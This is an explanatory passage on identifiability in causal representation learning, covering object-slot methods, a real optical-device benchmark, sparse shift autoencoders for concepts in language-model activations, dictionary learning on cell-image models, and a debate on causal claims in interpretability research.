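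Identical objects also make it hard to compare the images before and after an action. If two identical balls start on opposite sides of a circle and both move halfway round it, the final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must give the same output for both images. But if each output had followed one ball smoothly, the two outputs would have swapped. The encoder must therefore jump at some point during the turn, reassigning its outputs to different balls. If an action crosses that point, f(x̃) no longer equals f(x) + δ′, even if the action moves only one ball slightly.

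Mansouri and colleagues first split the image into objects. They used slot attention, a type of neural network that assigns parts of an image to a small number of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. A small network, the same one for every slot, then extracts each object's properties from its slot. Since the slots have no fixed order, the training procedure finds the pair of slots, one before the action and one after, that best fits the guessed shift, and applies the shift only to that pair. A second term in the loss requires the slots to contain enough information to redraw the image.

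The guarantee assumes that each object occupies its own set of pixels and that those pixels determine the object's properties. It relies on 2023 results by Jack Brady and co-authors and by Sébastien Lachapelle and co-authors on when a model can separate a scene into objects. Once the model has separated the objects, the 2022 theorem applies to each one under the same regularity condition.

Sharing one network between the objects also reduces the number of actions needed. If there are k objects with d properties each, an ordinary encoder needs k × d different shifts, while the new method needs d. Four balls on a flat surface would take two shifts instead of eight, because the network learns from one ball being pushed to the right how to read the horizontal positions of the others too. The saving was larger in a test with four objects, where the new method came close to perfect recovery with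 about 100 training samples, while an ordinary network needed about 100 times as many, even though its objects were distinguishable.

The next table gives the MCC for recovering positions in simple two-dimensional scenes, as published in 2023.

| Method | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method, distinguishable objects | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2022 method, interchangeable objects | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
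| Slots trained with actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Slots trained only to redraw images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows come from the same network, so the fall in its scores shows how much the 2022 method depended on telling the objects apart. Mansouri and colleagues describe 1/k as an upper limit on the score when k objects are interchangeable. In their own results, however, the network exceeded this limit when it also had to recover colour, size and rotation, scoring 0.58 with two objects, 0.42 with three and 0.27 with four.

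The last row shows that separating the objects was enough to recover their positions in these scenes. Its scores come from the principal components of the slots (the directions in which the slots vary most), and training on actions did not give better scores. Mansouri and colleagues suggest this is because slot attention already receives information about each pixel's position.

Actions helped more on harder tasks. With colour, size and rotation included, the full method scored 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for slots trained only to reconstruct images. In three-dimensional scenes, where the task was to recover position and colour, it scored 0.99, compared with about 0.69. All the scenes were synthetic, with at most four objects and plain backgrounds.

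## Real measurements and features inside trained models

Ahuja, Mansouri, Liu and their co-authors tested their methods on simulated data, so they knew the true latent variables. With real measurements, these are rarely known. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge took real measurements from an optical device whose settings they controlled, so they could check the results against known variables. They tested three methods from causal representation learning, which aims to recover causally meaningful variables from raw data. The Mila papers belong to the same field.

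### A test with real images

The device is a tunnel with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. The latent variables are the five settings that control it: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. The observations are the camera's images and the readings of several light and angle sensors.

The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β, where β allows for light that leaks through. Turning both filters by 10 degrees therefore leaves the brightness unchanged. Reflections from the filter frames still show the two angles at the edge of the image, however, so the observation map is injective. To check this, Gamella and colleagues trained a network on images labelled with the true settings, and it could predict all five from new images. These images, unlike those in the Mila experiments,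 contain noise because the lamp flickers and the camera makes small errors. To measure the effect of the noise, the researchers built a simulator that produces noise-free images from the same settings, and ran every method on both kinds of data.

The first method, by Simon Buchholz and co-authors, compares images taken under normal conditions with images taken after someone has shifted the average of one latent variable. With 60,000 images, its MCC was 0.89 on the simulated data but 0.29 on the real data. In both cases, the settings followed the distribution the method assumes, so Gamella and colleagues concluded that the method is highly sensitive to noise.

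The second method, CITRIS, uses sequences labeled with the variable that was changed at each step. It failed even without noise. The average R² between each true variable and the learned variables that should match it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true variables to choose among trained models, because a practical user would not have those variables.

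The third method looks for information that two instruments share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. With the camera and an angle sensor, it failed to recover the filter angle, even though the sensor's reading is almost an exact copy of that angle. The image encoder was at fault, but a network with the same architecture could learn the angles from labelled images. Results on simulated data were similar. Training can evidently miss information in the images, much as it stalled on overlapping pairs of coordinates in the 2022 Mila experiments.

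None of the three methods learns from sparse perturbations, so the test provides little direct evidence about the 2022 theorems. The tunnel would suit such a method, since an experimenter could raise one brightness setting by a fixed amount and compare the images before and after. Noise would be a problem there too, because the 2022 theory assumes that the latent state determines the image exactly. Gamella and colleagues also point out that they chose how the five settings depend on one another, so the test can't show whether latent variables in nature meet a method's assumptions.

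### From variables in the world to concepts in a model

A network trained on large amounts of text or images turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, want to know which concepts these numbers encode, such as the language of a sentence or whether a request is harmful. This differs from recovering the variables that generated the data, because a model may not encode some of those variables, and it may encode distinctions that are useful for prediction but don't match any concept a person would name.

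To apply identifiability theory to activations, researchers treat the concepts as the latent variables z. A text is x = g(z), and the model turns it into activations h. They then usually assume that the whole path from concepts to activations is linear:

h = Wz

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the activations move when one concept changes. This assumption removes the nonlinear distortion that made the earlier problems hard. As evidence for the hypothesis, researchers cite the success of linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of activations, and steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's output.

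Linearity alone does not separate the concepts, because rotating them and adjusting W to match gives the same activations. There may also be far more concepts than activations, in which case W has more columns than rows and no linear encoder can undo it. Sparse autoencoders address both problems by relying on the assumption that each input involves only a few concepts. They are trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while using only a few of their thousands of features for each input.

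Dictionary learning, an older field, offers guarantees that sparse codes are unique, but typically only when the directions in W are nearly uncorrelated. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that language models violate this condition, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. One sparse autoencoder may then find interpretable features while another with equally good training scores finds different ones.

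### Encoding differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues' remedy is to encode the difference between two texts instead of each text separately. Suppose one text describes a pretty pink round frame and the other an ugly grey round frame. The colour and the judgement change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Subtracting the activations gives

h̃ − h = W(z̃ − z) = Wδ

where δ is the change in the concepts. Everything that stays the same cancels out, so only the concepts that change somewhere in the data set matter. The method can therefore work even if the model encodes more concepts than it has activations, provided that the concepts that change have linearly independent directions.

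A linear encoder R turns each difference into a code, and a linear decoder Q rebuilds the difference from the code. Perfect reconstruction means that QRWδ = Wδ for every pair, where W now contains only the columns for concepts that change. If the observed changes span all directions, it follows that QRW = W, so RW can't lose any information. When the code has one entry per changing concept, RW is an invertible square matrix L, and the code is

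δ̂ = Lδ

The first guarantee is that the learner recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear transformation. This is not enough for steering, because a vector taken from the decoder may still change every concept at once.

The second guarantee comes from limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the code to the average number of concepts that change. Suppose half the pairs change only the language of a word and the other half only its gender. The correct code (δ₁, δ₂) has one non-zero entry per pair, while the mixed code (δ₁ + δ₂, δ₁ − δ₂) has two, which exceeds the limit. In general, an entry that mixes two concepts is non-zero whenever either of them changes, so it is non-zero more often than an entry that follows only one. The limit therefore rules out mixing, and the learner recovers the changes up to permutation and scaling.

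One of the proof's two further conditions is that, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others. With three concepts, it is enough for some pairs to change the first and second, some the second and third, and some the first and third, so no pair has to change only one concept. If two concepts always change together, the learner can't separate them.

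The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, because otherwise different changes can cancel. Suppose equal numbers of pairs have changes of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct code has four non-zero entries for every three pairs. The mixed code (δ₁ − δ₂, δ₂) turns the three changes into (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which also have four, so a limit on non-zero entries can't exclude it. Joshi and colleagues test their method on contrasts such as masculine and feminine, and the theorem covers those tests only if the size of the change differs from pair to pair.

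### What the method takes from the Mila theorems

Joshi and colleagues say that their linear step reuses proof strategies common to several earlier papers, including the 2022 paper by Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio. In an appendix, they follow the 2022 proof more closely to show that if concept changes add vectors to the activations, the map from concepts to activations must be affine. They don't restate the regularity condition that the 2022 proof requires. The earlier sine function is therefore a counterexample to their result if each concept always changes by the same amount, but not if the size of the change varies continuously.

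The central lemma of the sparsity step comes from a 2023 paper by Sébastien Lachapelle and co-authors, including Bengio. Danru Xu and co-authors used the lemma again in 2024. The 2022 method requires knowing which pairs share an action, and each action must add the same shift every time. The sparsity step allows every pair to have its own shift and needs no information about which concepts changed, but it has to assume linearity.

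Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use the 2022 proof more directly in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. They study the concepts behind a particular behaviour, such as how a model answers when asked whether the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. In their example, the model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, and the two for accountants differ only in gender.

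Their main assumption is that, for every concept, there are two classes whose only necessary difference is that concept. The learner searches the two classes for examples whose codes differ by a guessed shift in one variable, because it never sees the same biography before and after a change. If the log-probabilities of the behaviours are also linear in the concepts, up to a shared constant, and there are enough classes, the learner recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation. The one-variable shifts then remove the remaining mixing of concepts, as in the 2022 theorem.

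Goyal and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B's activations for real biographies, paired with simulated behaviour. The MCC was 0.81, compared with 0.54 without the shift constraint and 0.51 for the two sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the behaviour. They caution that this last comparison is limited because sparse autoencoders aren't trained to predict a behaviour. When they applied the method to Llama's real refusals, they interpreted the two learned variables as harmfulness and topic, but had no true variables to compare them with.

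### How well the shift method works

Joshi and colleagues tested their autoencoder on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table gives the MCC for Gemma. GemmaScope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. The probe is a linear predictor trained on concept labels, which the other two methods don't use.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Probe with labels |
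|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated language changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The shift autoencoder's advantage is largest in the first row, where the data are word pairs that change between English and French or between English and German. Sparse autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves did no better than GemmaScope, scoring between 0.50 and 0.55. The advantage almost disappeared on Pythia, where the shift autoencoder scored 0.71 and a public sparse autoencoder scored 0.70.

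The other rows come from existing benchmarks, and the probe scored highest on all of them. The gain over GemmaScope on refusal is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.04). On Pythia, the shift autoencoder scored lower than the public sparse autoencoder on sycophancy (0.43 against 0.49).

The word-pair data sets contain only about 100 to 200 examples, and small samples inflate the MCC. If 1,000 learned variables were pure noise, the best match to a single concept over 150 pairs would still have a correlation of nearly 0.3. That is far below 0.90, but the inflation makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

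The training procedure also departs from the theorem. It limits the sum of the absolute values in the code instead of the number of non-zero entries, because that number has no useful gradient. It also makes the code as long as the list of activations, since nobody knows how many concepts change in ordinary text. When Joshi and colleagues made the code longer than the number of changing concepts, the MCC fell substantially but steering became more accurate. Across methods, a higher MCC generally went with better steering, but good steering evidently doesn't require a high MCC.

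Some of the steering results are encouraging. The shift autoencoder learned a direction from English to French using words for occupations, and that direction also worked on words for household objects. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better on the household words than simple baselines. Joshi and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't claim that their method is better in general. They did not test it on large benchmarks, and they call for more evaluation before anyone relies on it for AI safety.

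### Features in models of cells

Hartford now leads a research unit at Valence Labs and holds a fellowship at the University of Manchester. His work on trained models concerns microscopy. He co-wrote *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2025), which examines networks trained to fill in missing patches in images of cells. Biologists had altered many of the cells by switching off a gene. The networks' activations already showed whether two such changes had similar effects, but not how the effects differed.

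Donhauser and colleagues looked for features that describe these differences. The largest variations between cells are often unrelated to the altered gene, since all cells grow and divide. They therefore used images of unaltered control cells as weak supervision. They rescaled the activations so that the control cells varied equally in every direction, a step called whitening. If control cells have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a genetic change that moves both by 2 becomes a movement of 0.2 in the first and 2 in the second. The algorithm then gives more weight to the second movement, which is larger relative to the normal variation between cells, when it looks for features.

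They also replaced the usual encoder with a step-by-step search. In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm picks the five features that best match the activations, subtracts their contribution and continues with what is left. At most 100 of the 8,192 features can therefore be active. Without whitening, 55 features went almost unused, compared with 7,640 in a standard sparse autoencoder. With whitening, the numbers were 341 and 8,026.

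To see how much information the features kept, Donhauser and colleagues trained linear probes on the original activations and on versions rebuilt from the features. Probes on the original activations identified 23 cell types with 97% accuracy, and those on the rebuilt activations did almost as well. For 39 groups of related genes, accuracy was only 32% with the original activations, and the rebuilt ones lost part of that signal. Whitening improved these results. The new algorithm and a standard sparse autoencoder performed similarly on the probes, but the new algorithm's features responded more selectively to particular cell types and genetic changes.

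According to the study, dictionary learning differs from causal representation learning in two ways. It seeks a large set of features, few of which are active at once, rather than a small number of variables. It is also used here to interpret a model after training, whereas causal representation learning tries to build a representation that is interpretable from the start.

Donhauser and colleagues show that their features correlate with known cell types and genetic changes, but they offer no identifiability theorem, and another set of features could fit equally well. The 2022 theorem wouldn't apply to their data as it stands, because they compare populations of altered and unaltered cells rather than the same cell before and after a change. They also can't tell whether the missing information on the harder tasks is due to their algorithm, the size of the model or a failure of the linearity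 assumption.

### Whether interpretability needs causal assumptions

Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar, who worked on the shift autoencoder, make a broader case for this kind of theory in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). *Position* argues that interpretability findings often fail on new inputs because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. It distinguishes three kinds of claim. A probe that predicts refusal from activations shows a correlation. An experiment that changes the activations and makes refusals more common shows an average effect. The third kind of claim, about what the model would have done on one particular prompt if its activations had been different, requires assumptions beyond either kind of evidence.

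In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They call these gaps between claim and evidence "potential" because the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Second, they argue that even the right kind of experiment may leave several explanations that fit the results. Researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which explanations remain and what data would distinguish them. How much they need to distinguish depends on the task. Any affine mixture of the concepts is enough to sort inputs into two classes, but editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires the individual concepts.

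The strongest opposing view comes from Neel Nanda and co-authors, who had already argued for a pragmatic approach in 2025. They argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would advance a practical goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, a method that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if its features are not unique. The shift-autoencoder experiments give this view some support, since steering improved while the MCC fell.

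Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations, and they cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. These failures are a good reason not to trust a single benchmark, but they don't show that an identifiability theorem would have prevented them, because someone would still have to check the theorem's assumptions about the model's concepts. Testing on different data can expose such failures without a theorem, though only for the kinds of change researchers think to try.

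The causal approach has its own difficulty, which Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald illustrate with two quantities, A and B, in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). Suppose a scientist believes that A causes B, and so predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will leave A unchanged. A colleague forces B to 5 and A changes, but the scientist replies that the colleague must have interfered with A as well. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, the prediction can never fail, even if B causes A.

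The same problem arises in steering experiments. If adding an "honesty" vector also makes a model more polite, either the vector mixes two concepts or honesty affects politeness inside the model. The sparse perturbation theorems avoid this ambiguity by assuming that each action changes only certain variables. Jørgensen and colleagues describe five ways to decide which actions count as interventions so that experiments can still prove a causal model wrong.
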